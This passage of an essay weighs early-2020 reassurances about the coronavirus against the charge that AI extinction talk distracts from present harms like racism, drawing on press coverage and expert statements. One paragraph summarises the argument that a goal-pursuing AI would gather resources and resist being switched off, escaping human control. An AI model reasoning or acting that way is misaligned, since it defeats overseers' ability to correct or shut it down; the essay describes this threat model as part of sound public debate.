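# Playing Down Speculative Risks, and the Charge That They Distract from Present Harms Such as Racism

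## The two complaints and the arguments behind them

When a danger has not yet done much damage, some journalists and experts tell the public not to worry, or say that attention should go to harm that is already happening, such as racism or a familiar disease. Their critics reply that this advice leaves people unprepared. People had much the same dispute about the coronavirus in the first weeks of 2020 as they have had about artificial intelligence (AI), most loudly since 2023.

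In late January 2020, Bob Herman wrote in Axios (2020) that people who feared the new coronavirus but had skipped their flu shot had "got it backwards". The virus had by then killed 106 people, all in China, while flu had killed 8,200 that season in the United States alone. Three years later, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) replied to an open letter that raised the prospect of a catastrophic future and called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. DAIR wrote that "it is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and called for regulation of what AI companies were already doing to workers, artists and others.

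Herman's line now reads badly because the coronavirus went on to kill millions of people. Nobody knows yet how DAIR's statement will read. But the outcome alone can't settle whether advice was reasonable when it was given, so it helps to set out the arguments behind both statements before judging them.

### Reassurance, speculative risk, present harm

Reassurance is a public message that a danger is small, unlikely or under control, meant to lower worry.

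A speculative risk is a possible harm whose probability nobody can estimate from a record of similar past events. Seasonal flu has such a record. On 31 January 2020, Scientific American reported, Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, contrasted flu with the new coronavirus. He could guarantee that flu cases would fall by March and April and predict roughly how many people would die, but with the new virus "there's a lot of unknowns". "Speculative" here describes how little evidence there is for estimating a risk, not how improbable the risk is.

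A present harm is damage that identifiable people are already suffering, such as racist harassment or a biased decision by an AI system. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list several present harms from AI, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

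One event can be a present harm in one place and a speculative risk in another. In January 2020, people in Wuhan were dying of the coronavirus, while Americans did not yet know whether or how badly it would affect them.

### The unpreparedness argument

The unpreparedness argument is the claim that dismissing an emerging risk as speculative or as a distraction leads people and governments to prepare too little or too late. For any particular case it needs four premises:

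1. Prominent voices dismissed the risk.
2. The evidence and the stakes at the time did not justify dismissing it.
3. The dismissal reduced preparation.
4. Less preparation meant more harm.

If all four hold, the dismissal did avoidable damage.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 fits the pattern unusually well. Price and Connelly (2023) retell it in *Nature and the Machines* while objecting to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. NASA officials were scornful, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded with seven people aboard. The evidence was good, since the people giving the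 warning had designed the part. The officials who dismissed the warning were also the ones deciding whether to launch, so their dismissal clearly made a difference.

Newspapers and television experts, by contrast, don't order masks for hospitals or close airports. For premise 3 to hold, their reassurances about a virus must have led readers or officials to do less than they otherwise would have. Quoting embarrassing headlines doesn't show that this happened. Premise 4 needs separate support, because some preparations don't work.

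Hindsight is most misleading in judging premise 2, which should be tested against what people knew at the time and what they stood to lose. Price and Connelly's rule of thumb is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose the pandemic had a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a million people. The expected toll would be 10,000, which is more than the 8,200 flu deaths in Herman's comparison. Someone who thought the pandemic 99% likely to fizzle out could still have had good reason to prepare for it. For a speculative risk, however, nobody can simply look up the probability.

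A sound argument against dismissing one risk doesn't establish a general rule against dismissing risks. Some warnings are false alarms, meaning that no serious harm follows, either because the danger never existed or because people acted on the warning. A society that prepared fully for every one of them would have fewer resources for other problems.

### The AI debate and its two camps

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two main routes to it. The first is accidents and misuse. For example, AI might give a small group the expert help it needs to make a deadly pathogen. The second is AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The argument for this route is that it is difficult to specify exactly what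 people want, and that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and to keep itself running, since it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. If such a system were far more capable than people, they might not be able to stop it.

AI safety researchers work mainly on dangers of this sort, while AI ethics researchers work mainly on what existing systems do, including bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and energy use. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself largely on the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, with ethics forming around principles such as fairness and accountability and around the experience of the communities that AI affects. *Mind the Gap!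 Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes safety researchers as treating "alignment", or getting an AI system to do what people want, as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about facts. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control, while ethics researchers give this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. Bristow et al. also insist that the two camps are stereotypes and that plenty of people fit neither. The distraction complaint isn't confined to the ethics camp. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made it in an interview that Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human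 extinction 'absurd use of our time'*.

The ethics camp's concerns are often called "near-term" and the safety camp's "long-term", but both labels are misleading. Häggström recalls that as late as 2021 researchers tended to measure the time until AI could rival humanity for control in decades; by mid-2024 many estimates had shrunk to single-digit years. He proposes dropping "long-term" because the word is confusing when applied to something that many leading experts think may happen this decade. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* rejects the short estimates, while acknowledging that they are the consensus in the industry. "Near-term" is misleading because bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, as Bristow and colleagues observe. They add that the label can make people who care about these things sound short-sighted,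 while "long-term" flatters the other side. Distinguishing present harms from speculative risks avoids the problem because it implies nothing about how long the harms will last or how soon the risks could materialize.

### The distraction charge

The distraction charge is the claim that attention to a speculative risk reduces the attention, money or political effort that present harms receive. In *Mind the Gap!* the worry is about "deferred justice", in which fairness for marginalised groups has to wait until somebody has dealt with the hypothetical catastrophe. The charge has four premises as well:

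1. Attention and resources are limited.
2. The speculative risk takes some of them.
3. What it takes comes from present harms rather than from elsewhere.
4. The attention and resources would do more good if they went to present harms.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention and resources are limited, or that a much-discussed risk uses some of them up. Premise 3 is easier to dispute. Häggström considers two neighbouring fields within a larger one, which here can be AI safety and AI ethics within all serious thinking about what AI does to society. If the larger field gets a fixed amount of attention, any gain for AI safety is a loss for AI ethics. But alarm about safety risks may also convince people that the larger field matters more than they had thought, and then AI ethics can gain too. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, all on discrimination, and after a wave of extinction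 warnings it runs thirty, twelve of them on discrimination. The share has dropped from 100% to 40%, but readers see more stories about discrimination than before, and the extra AI stories replace ones about sport or property prices. Premise 3 is false in this case, even though attention was limited and the speculative risk took plenty of it.

Price and Connelly find it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. That is a fair reply to the claim that worry about one danger must displace worry about another. It is weaker when resources are fixed, as with a research grant that can go to only one of two applicants.

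Some critics describe a different mechanism that doesn't depend on a fixed pool. In the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues, talk of extinction draws investment into AI, gives technology executives a leading role in public debate, and turns the attention of companies and legislators to systems that don't exist yet. Present harms then go unaddressed because of who sets the agenda. This is still a claim that less effort goes into addressing present harms, so it could support premise 3, but it needs its own evidence.

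Premise 4 is a comparison of value, so a critic can defend it without denying that the speculative risk exists. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responds to a public statement that ranked preventing extinction from AI among the world's priorities. It argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asks whether the threat is as pressing as the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were at the time.

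### How both arguments can be sound

Both arguments can be sound when they concern different dangers. Perhaps commentators were wrong to dismiss the coronavirus, and perhaps talk of AI catastrophe does crowd out work on discrimination. Less obviously, both can be sound about the same danger.

Suppose a health department has a hundred staff, all working on flu, when reports arrive of a new virus abroad. If the director says there is nothing to worry about and assigns nobody, the department may be unprepared, and the unpreparedness argument applies. If the director moves ninety people to the new virus, flu vaccination collapses and people die of flu unnecessarily, so the distraction charge applies. The first few people assigned to a neglected danger can do a lot, such as ordering tests and finding out how the virus spreads, but the ninetieth adds much less. The complaint that the danger was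 wrongly dismissed is therefore about assigning nobody, while the complaint that it is taking too much is about the last few people moved. They contradict each other only when both are about how the same person should spend the next hour of work, and public debate is rarely that specific.

"It is speculative" and "it is a distraction" are different reasons for setting a risk aside, although people often give them together. The first is about evidence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues, for example, that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, until planning around them becomes impractical. If so, it would be impractical even for a government with unlimited staff. The second reason is about attention taken from other problems, so it can apply to a danger that everyone accepts. Herman described the coronavirus as a serious health threat but thought that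 some of the new vigilance would be more useful if people directed it at flu. The Brookings article accepts that AI developers must eventually deal with existential risk, but argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. DAIR gave both reasons, calling the risks hypothetical and the discussion of them a dangerous distraction.

Neither reason is a claim that a risk is small. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, did make that claim about the coronavirus in January 2020. "The risk is trivial," he said in KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You*. But according to the same article, the big question was how easily the virus spread between people, and the answer was still unknown. Not knowing how easily a virus spreads is no reason to call the risk trivial, though there may be other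 reasons to do so.

Because of this difference, the two complaints need different replies. Better evidence that a danger is real answers the complaint that it is speculative, but someone who called it a distraction can still say that the money would do more good elsewhere. The distraction charge can be answered with evidence that attention to AI as a whole has grown, though such evidence doesn't show that AI could cause a catastrophe. The reasons behind the complaints overlap at premise 4 of the distraction charge, because how much good an hour's work on a danger does depends partly on whether the danger is real. Häggström, who thinks that the AI danger is real, accepts that if existential risk from AI were only a ghost story, there would be a strong case for spending the resources on something else.

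## What newspapers and experts said about the coronavirus in early 2020

The unpreparedness argument starts from the premise that prominent people dismissed the risk, and in the case of the coronavirus, many did. From late January to early March 2020, American journalists, officials and doctors, including some leading specialists in infectious disease, repeatedly told the public that the virus was a minor danger. But others gave plain warnings in the same weeks, often in the same newspapers, so the premise isn't true of "the media" or "the experts" as a whole.

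### What people could know, and when

On 14 January the World Health Organization (WHO) relayed a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread between people. Six days later China disclosed that 14 health workers had caught it. Daniel Lucey, an infectious disease specialist at Georgetown University, knew then that the virus would spread much farther, he recalled in a December 2020 KFF Health News article, *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*. On 23 January the Chinese government sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 10 million people, and soon afterwards most of the surrounding province.

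The main open question was whether people could pass the virus on before they felt ill. SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases with higher death rates, become contagious only once a patient has symptoms, so hospitals could isolate patients in time. SARS had disappeared by 2004, and many specialists expected the new outbreak to follow the same course. But as early as 22 January, the health news site STAT described possible transmission by people with few or no symptoms, according to Liberal Currents' *Can We Afford Freedom of Press in a Pandemic?*, a review of the early coverage. China's health minister announced on 26 January that the virus was spreading during its incubation period. The next day the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it had no clear evidence of this.

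The table lists events beside public statements from about the same time. It draws on the two articles above, a fact check (The Dispatch's *Did the Media 'Minimize the Risk' of Coronavirus Early On?*), an Associated Press chronology (WHYY's *As Trump played down coronavirus, health experts' alarm grew*, 2020) and a defence of the press (The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19*).

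| Date (2020) | What happened | What people said in public | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 January | China discloses infections among health workers and closes Wuhan | Saad Omer of Yale writes in the New York Times that there is "no excuse for not getting ready for the worst" | The Dispatch |
| 24 January | The death toll reaches 26; the US has two cases | Howard Markel, a historian of medicine, writes in the Washington Post that the virus may be neither very contagious nor very deadly | KFF Health News |
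| 28 January | Other countries report spread between people | CDC director Robert Redfield calls the immediate risk to Americans low | The Dispatch |
| 30–31 January | The WHO declares an emergency, and the US follows | Former CDC director Tom Frieden warns in the Post that the country isn't prepared for the next pandemic | The Bulwark |
| 1 February | Cases in China keep climbing | US Surgeon General Jerome Adams tweets a rhyme: the risk is low for coronavirus but high for flu | Liberal Currents |
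| 5 February | The US has about a dozen cases | Nancy Messonnier of the CDC says "We're preparing as if this is a pandemic" | WHYY |
| 13–14 February | China reports 1,716 infected health workers | A Stanford physician tells the news site Recode that the odds of meeting the virus at work are "astonishingly low" | Liberal Currents |
| 25 February | Outbreaks grow in Italy, South Korea and Iran | Messonnier says that spread in the US is now a question of when, not if | WHYY |
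| 29 February | Adams tells people to stop buying masks | Anthony Fauci says that nobody needs to change their daily habits at the moment | Liberal Currents |
| 11–13 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic; the US declares a national emergency | President Trump, who had played the virus down until early March, makes the declaration | The Dispatch |

### Four ways of telling people not to worry

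Many of the reassuring articles compared the virus with flu. On 24 January, William Schaffner called the risk trivial in Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News) and predicted that the coronavirus would be "a blip on the horizon" beside influenza. The Washington Post headlined an article of 1 February "Get a grippe, America", a pun on an old word for flu, and called flu a much bigger threat "for now". On 18 February, the medical journal JAMA released a podcast whose title described the flu epidemic as more serious than coronavirus in the United States, and a week later it published a large infographic with a similar message. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED updated its comparison on 27 February and kept the headline *The Flu Is Still a Bigger Health Threat in the U.S* (2020).

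The death tolls in these articles were accurate as far as anyone knew, but the articles compared several months of flu deaths with the first few weeks of deaths from a fast-spreading disease. Reported coronavirus deaths rose about eightfold in a week, from 26 on 24 January to 213 by 31 January (the latter figure is from the psychiatrist Dinah Miller, 2020). Over roughly the same week, the CDC's estimate of American flu deaths that season rose from 6,600 to 10,000. Two more weeks at that rate would have taken coronavirus deaths past the flu total. The growth slowed, and deaths worldwide were only about 3,500 in early March, but readers who saw just the two totals couldn't tell that one was growing much faster than the other.

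If the virus behaved like flu, that was also a reason for concern. In MPR News' *Why the world cares more about the new coronavirus than the flu* (2020), the modeller Christian Althaus explained that SARS spread largely through a few patients who each infected many others, so officials could concentrate on finding those few. The new virus seemed to spread more evenly, as flu does, which made every missed case more dangerous.

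Some people flatly predicted that there would be no disaster. On 31 January the news site Vox tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." The tweet advertised an article from two days earlier by Julia Belluz, who had been much less sure. She thought the virus was unlikely to spread widely in the United States, but, as The Bulwark points out, she wrote that there were "too many unknowns" and that readers should brace themselves for an escalation. Three days after the tweet, Vox tweeted that the virus was on track to become a pandemic. It later deleted the original tweet. On 8 February David Agus, a professor of medicine, told CBS viewers that the coronavirus would not cause "a major issue in the United States". As late as 2 March Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist in Philadelphia, said on public television that he couldn't imagine it doing even a tenth of the damage that flu does every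 year.

Liberal Currents found that the headlines and tweets for many of the pieces it reviewed were bolder than the articles themselves. It excuses the writers but not the publications, since far more people see a headline than read the article.

Other writers explained why people were afraid. Schaffner said that the virus caused anxiety because it was new, mysterious and from "an exotic place". On 31 January the Post ran a column about how human brains make the coronavirus seem scarier than it is. Miller compared the public's worries to those of one of her patients, a heavy smoker who was anxious about tomatoes. On 28 February the legal scholar Cass Sunstein saw "probability neglect" in the public's reaction, meaning that people focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. In early March Quartz's *The Psychology of Coronavirus Fear* still described some of the anxiety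 as "disproportionate", but acknowledged that nobody knew how deadly the disease was. By 26 March Sunstein was arguing that a cost-benefit analysis supported strong measures against the virus.

These explanations assume that the fear is excessive. People may well underrate flu because they are used to it and overrate new diseases because they aren't, but we can't infer from that tendency how dangerous a particular virus is. Someone who had carefully worked out that a pandemic was likely would have looked to these writers much like someone who was biased.

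Officials said that the risk was low for the time being, and people could easily miss the qualification. On 27 January Messonnier said that the virus wasn't spreading in American communities "at this time" and that the risk "remains low". Axios reported this under the headline *Americans still have low risk of coronavirus infection, CDC says* (2020). She was right about that day, as far as anyone could tell, but people who ask about a risk usually want to know what to do about the coming weeks. In an article of 3 February by Soumya Karlamangla (2020), the epidemiologist Brandon Brown asked why Americans should be afraid of something that hadn't killed anyone in their country. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) likens that kind of remark to telling people not to panic about an approaching asteroid because it is still several weeks away.

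Maps of confirmed cases probably encouraged the same mistake. Dawn Stover (2020) complained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in late March that people who saw few or no cases in their area had concluded that they were at little risk, though hardly anyone had been tested. The counts also went out of date quickly. *Topic Analysis of Traditional and Social Media News Coverage* (Chipidza, Akbaripourdibazar and colleagues, 2021) gives the confirmed American total as 149 on 4 March, 1,663 on 12 March and 33,276 on 22 March. Some of that rise came from wider testing, which means that the earlier counts had missed cases and were not a good reason to feel safe.

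### How one quotation spread

Schaffner's "blip" reached readers across the country within days. USA Today reprinted the KFF Health News story, and Axios, The Hill and Business Insider cited it. FlaglerLive, a local site in Florida, ran the story on 25 January, and LevittownNow in Pennsylvania ran it on 27 January. The Philadelphia Inquirer published it on 29 January under the byline of the story's reporter, Liz Szabo (2020). An editorial writer at the McCook Gazette, a small Nebraska newspaper, also quoted the line. Szabo repeated the comparison on Connecticut Public Radio, in KFF Health News' *Listen*.

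Schaffner made the point again to The Washington Times (2020), saying that the coronavirus's impact on the country would be "very tiny in comparison" with that of flu. On 4 February the Advisory Board (2020), which produces a digest for hospital executives, was still circulating his remark about exotic places, along with Offit's joke that flu needed a scarier name, such as "XZ-47 virus".

These headlines are better described as reflecting one specialist's opinion, most of it given to one reporter, than as separate examples of complacency. The original article also had caveats that a reader who saw only the word "blip" would have missed. Szabo wrote that the outbreak should be taken seriously, and she quoted Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, on how unpredictable coronaviruses can be. In 2015 a single MERS patient in a Seoul emergency room had infected 82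 people and partly shut down one of the world's best hospitals.

### The experts' part in it

Journalists' main defence, which is largely true, is that they reported what experts told them. Liberal Currents lists seven statements of the kind that people later held against the press, all from specialists or public health bodies. Slate Star Codex accepts the defence because reporters who set out to correct specialists usually make things worse, but it criticises reporters for not asking the experts how confident they were. "It probably won't be a disaster" could mean a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people was surely front-page news.

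The experts have mostly admitted that they misjudged the virus. Offit joked about having been wrong in front of millions of people. Lawrence Gostin, who directs a health law institute at Georgetown, told KFF Health News that he underestimated the virus for the first few weeks, after two decades of alarms about outbreaks that did little harm in the United States. Céline Gounder, an infectious disease specialist, said that colleagues had been reluctant to predict the big pandemic they had long expected "for fear of seeming alarmist".

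Fauci was more forgiving. He said it was reasonable in January to assume that the new virus would turn out like SARS or MERS, and that nobody would have listened to an order to close the country over three or four cases. He seems right about closing the country, but that is a poor defence of calling the risk trivial, because there was plenty to do short of a shutdown. Fauci's institute met about a vaccine on 10 January and began work five days later. His researchers knew that the outbreak might end before anyone needed a vaccine, but went ahead because, as he put it, they had no idea what was going to happen.

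Good forecasters also underestimated the outbreak. According to Slate Star Codex, on 20 February the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had picked for their record of accurate predictions gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases within a month. The total passed 200,000 in that time. The US stock market had reached a record high on 12 February. So the doctors who expected the outbreak to fade made a mistake that skilled forecasters and investors shared, though few of the doctors had given a probability.

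### Politicians and conservative media

President Donald Trump was the most prominent person to play the virus down, and he did so for longer than most newspapers. He told a rally on 10 February that it was "going to be fine". On 23 February he said it was "very much under control", and on 28 February he accused the press of "hysteria". On 9 March, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Comparing the New Coronavirus to the Flu*, he tweeted that flu had killed 37,000 Americans that winter and the coronavirus had killed 22, and argued that life and the economy should carry on.

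Some of this echoed what doctors had been saying. But Trump, by his own account, was minimizing a danger he had recognized. He called the virus "deadly stuff" in a private conversation with the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February, and on 19 March he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down", because he didn't want to create a panic. Schaffner and Offit, by contrast, seem to have believed what they told the public.

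Several of Trump's allies went further and treated the alarm as a political attack. The radio host Rush Limbaugh said on 25 February that the media were hyping a pandemic to bring Trump down, and Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, said much the same three days later. Fox News's coverage was more mixed. On 3 February its website reported that experts expected a pandemic, but days later it published a piece in which one of its own doctors called the worst case "very unlikely". The Fox host Tucker Carlson warned on 28 January that the outbreak could become a global problem. Senator Tom Cotton and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also raised the alarm early, so the division didn't simply follow party lines.

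### The people who gave warnings

On 22 January the Washington Post published an article arguing that it was already too late to keep the virus out of the United States and that the question was how bad things would get. By 27 January it had followed this with several opinion pieces and an editorial calling for action. On 4 February Jeremy Konyndyk, a former official in the Obama administration, urged Post readers to prepare for the worst case and warned that an outbreak like Wuhan's would badly strain American hospitals.

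On 26 January, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, wrote for CNBC that global spread appeared inevitable. He called for quick tests that clinics could run themselves instead of sending samples to specialized laboratories. On 2 February, the New York Times reported that the virus looked increasingly likely to become a pandemic. Fauci told the paper that it was "very, very transmissible" and would almost certainly become one. In a column that The Incidental Economist reprinted as *Lessons That Go Beyond the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), a Times health columnist wrote that "for once" he wouldn't tell readers not to worry, and suggested that they put their fear to use, starting with washing their hands.

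Kelsey Piper argued in Vox on 6 February that there was too much uncertainty to assure people they had nothing to worry about, and that false assurance could do harm. China had reported 24,324 cases, but she noted that the true number was probably higher because overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan were testing only the most severe cases. Nobody knew whether China could control the outbreak, or whether countries with weak health systems could find cases fast enough to prevent their own outbreaks. If both efforts failed, she wrote, deaths could reach the tens of thousands. She quoted the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who advised officials and reporters to stress how likely it was that things would get worse, instead of deriding people's fears. In a later article she urged readers to buy essential food and supplies.

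This forecast was far too optimistic. Piper thought that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", but millions of people died, far more than the tens of thousands she had mentioned. Slate Star Codex still holds her up as a model, because her advice to prepare didn't depend on the forecast being right. It was sound if the chance of a catastrophe was even 10 or 20 percent. Piper was more critical of herself. In a Twitter thread that The Bulwark quotes, she wrote that she hadn't wanted to sound alarmist or to get ahead of health officials, who were still describing the risk as low.

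Many people were already worried about the virus in January 2020. In a Morning Consult poll of 24 to 26 January, 37% of Americans said they were very concerned about it. An Ipsos poll of Canadians on 27 and 28 January found that 49% saw it as a threat to the world, 30% as a threat to Canada, and 16% as a threat to themselves and their families. Karlamangla described Americans wearing masks on the subway and cancelling trips abroad. Many of the reassuring articles were therefore written in response to existing alarm. According to Stover, though, many Americans remained unconcerned until mid-March, when the outbreak began to disrupt their daily lives. People could be concerned about an outbreak abroad and still expect it to stay there, which would fit the Canadian figures.

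### Tufekci's criticism and The Bulwark's reply

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the most careful case against the press in an Atlantic article of 24 March, reprinted as Defense One's *It Wasn't Just Trump Who Got It Wrong* (2020). She argued that journalists had the important facts by 29 January but failed to put them together. That day, Chinese scientists estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine that each early patient had infected slightly more than two others. The old and the sick faced most of the danger, and fewer than 200 people had died. Taken separately, these facts made the virus look no worse than flu.

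The new disease would come on top of flu, in hospitals that keep few spare beds because spare beds cost money. Its patients had severe pneumonia and would need intensive care and ventilators. Once those ran out, people would also die of heart attacks and traffic accidents they would normally have survived. The paper also reported mild and even symptomless cases, which temperature checks at airports would miss. The Chinese government, which cares a great deal about its own survival, had just shut down a province of 50 million people. Tufekci concluded that a massive reaction would have been appropriate, but that a "soothing message" prevailed in much of the respectable press until about early March. She saw the reassuring pieces she cites as examples of a common attitude.

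The Bulwark replies that Tufekci, like critics with cruder motives, left out coverage that didn't fit her argument. It points to the Post's warnings and to front-page New York Times stories in the last week of February about outbreaks abroad and fears of a pandemic. It also examines a collage of supposedly complacent headlines circulating online. Several came from local television stations, and one from a business news site based in Norway. Another was the Atlantic's "You're Likely to Get the Coronavirus", which argued that a disease that is mild for most people is very hard to control. The collage included a Daily Beast column of 6 February about flu, but critics ignored the site's article from the day before about the worst case. The Bulwark concedes that some columnists were more concerned with racism than with the virus, but says such pieces were a tiny share of the coverage.

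The Bulwark has the stronger case on the dates, since the Times was not complacent in late February. It has also shown that the examples it is answering can't establish what was typical. Its own examples can't either, because they are also a selection of headlines. Many of the warnings it lists were opinion pieces by former officials and outside experts, and readers may have given them less weight than a newspaper's own health reporting, which is where "Get a grippe" appeared. Tufekci acknowledged that newspapers were covering the virus, but her complaint was that they lacked a clear and loud warning. Some good op-eds scattered among articles about flu do not amount to one.

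Some media scholars made the opposite complaint at the time. In *Let's stick to the facts on the coronavirus*, an opinion piece from 5 February, Katherine Foss (2020) objected to the heavy coverage of the virus and the "minimal attention" to flu. She cited the advice to medical students that hoofbeats usually mean horses, not zebras. On 19 February, in *Feeling panicked about coronavirus?*, Karin Wahl-Jorgensen (2020) argued that coverage of new epidemics often stokes unnecessary fear. Both complaints suggest that newspapers were not ignoring the virus.

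The daily digest in which KFF Health News summarized other outlets' reporting is a less partisan sample, since its editors weren't choosing headlines to win an argument about the press. The full headline of *What We Know About Wuhan Coronavirus* (2020), the digest for 22 January, called the virus far less dangerous than SARS. A couple of days later KFF Health News led with experts who thought the country was badly unprepared for a big pandemic. On 27 January, the message of *U.S. Coronavirus Count Has Ticked Up To 5* (2020) was that people shouldn't be panicking. Around 28 January KFF Health News reported experts' worries that Trump would overreact. *Lessons On Dangers Of Not Having Enough Doctors When An Epidemic Hits* (2020), a digest of opinion pieces on 29 January, included calls to do more to stop the virus spreading in the United States. Soon afterwards KFF Health News reported officials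 repeating that Americans were at low risk. These few headlines are thin evidence, but they suggest that an ordinary reader got both warnings and reassurance, with somewhat more reassurance.

### Counting articles instead of collecting them

A collection of headlines can prove that particular people said particular things, but not what share of the coverage those headlines made up, how many people saw them, or what readers did as a result. It can also misrepresent individuals. A critic could use Fauci as an example of either complacency or foresight, depending on which remarks they quoted. He told the Times in early February that a pandemic was almost certain. On 17 February USA Today quoted him in a headline calling the risk to the country "minuscule", although he added in the same interview that "we've got a problem" if testing in five cities found the virus spreading undetected. The next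 day he said it was disturbing that nobody knew how large the outbreak would become.

Some outlets also changed their headlines later. Mother Jones (2020) replaced the headline on a late January article comparing the virus to flu, and added an editor's note on 26 March explaining that knowledge of the virus had changed. BuzzFeed News changed a headline in which it had told people to worry about flu instead. Anyone counting headlines today therefore has to find the original versions first.

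Researchers have analysed pandemic coverage systematically, but mostly to answer other questions or for later weeks. Krawczyk and colleagues collected 26 million front-page articles from 172 online news sources in 11 countries for *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and found that about a quarter of those published between January and October 2020 concerned the pandemic. This figure measures attention to the virus over most of a year, and would include articles telling readers to worry about flu instead. Sumayya Ebrahim (2022), in *The corona chronicles*, found that online headlines in Italy, the United States and South Africa portrayed the disease as lethal and disruptive, but the headlines were from March. *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences' risk perception*, a review of such studies, reports only limited evidence on how far journalists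 used alarming language.

The sample studied by Chipidza and colleagues comes closest to the disputed period, but it starts on 4 March, when most of the articles in this dispute were at least a month old. They ran 3,271 newspaper articles, 40 cable news transcripts, 96,000 tweets and 1,000 Reddit posts through a program that groups words that tend to occur together, then labelled the groups by topic. Politics and the economy were more prominent than health, and there was relatively little about ventilators, social distancing or hygiene. They also found cable news hosts playing down the risk of infection. But sorting articles by topic doesn't separate those that reassured readers from those that warned them.

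## Warnings about racism during the outbreak

Some of the articles that critics now cite as complacent were about racism, not flu. In late January and February 2020, journalists in several countries warned that people who looked Chinese were facing abuse and suspicion because of the coronavirus. Conservative writers accused these journalists of caring more about racism than about the disease.

Whether this is fair depends on what each writer claimed. A writer can say that racism is also a harm of the outbreak while holding any view of how dangerous the virus is. But saying that fear of the virus is largely racism implies that the virus itself gives little reason for fear. Calling racism the greater danger ranks it above the virus, whose harm nobody could yet measure.

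### What the articles claimed

Several critics later cited an article that CNN (2020) published around 20 February. Its headline, preserved in a reprint by the local television station KVIA, was *What’s spreading faster than coronavirus in the US?*, followed by the answer "racist assaults and ignorant attacks against Asians". The article reports that a man in a New York subway station insulted a woman in a face mask and hit her on the head. On the Los Angeles subway, another man ranted for about ten minutes about dirty Chinese people while gesturing at a passenger who was Thai American. A restaurant in New York's Chinatown that used to fill about 100 tables a day was filling 20 to 30. Nothing in the text plays down the virus, and it claims only that racism was also doing harm. The headline compares how fast the two were spreading, but people who read no further could easily have thought it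 meant that racism was the greater danger.

In *Beware the pandemic panic* (2020), New York Times columnist Farhad Manjoo worried more about the possible reaction to the disease than about the disease itself. Manjoo wrote that panic might serve to justify "unnecessarily severe limits on movement and on civil liberties", especially for racial and religious minorities. KFF Health News dates the column to 29 January, when the virus had killed just over 130 people. SARS and MERS had each killed fewer than a thousand. Manjoo imagined the panic growing until it produced "global repression", but judged the virus by the deaths it had caused so far. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

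Parts of the column have held up better. Manjoo accepted that temporary restrictions might be justified if they were based on science, and feared that in a real pandemic many people would refuse vaccines out of distrust, as many later did. By 4 March, in *Coronavirus Is What You Get When You Ignore Science*, Manjoo was urging readers to pray for the precautionary principle.

The Australian socialist newspaper Green Left was blunter in *Coronavirus sparks outbreak of racism* (2020), published on 5 February, which opened by calling the virulence of the coronavirus "small compared with that of spreading anti-Chinese bigotry". Others thought the reaction was worse than the disease, but not mainly because of racism. The anthropologist Katherine Mason (2020) called for an end to broad quarantines of people who weren't sick in *International overreaction to the coronavirus is more dangerous than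 the virus itself*.

A Washington Post opinion piece of 3 February by Wendy Parmet, a professor of health law, and Michael Sinha is harder to classify. Its headline advised readers to be wary of an aggressive government response, and its critics summarized it as a warning that such a response would stigmatize marginalized groups. Someone who thought the virus extremely dangerous could still make this argument about the response. Parmet also had a medical reason for caution. In NPR's *U.S. Coronavirus Quarantine And Travel Limits* (2020), from the same day, she said that quarantine backfires because people "head for the hills" and don't seek care when they may be getting sick.

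### Was the fear itself racist?

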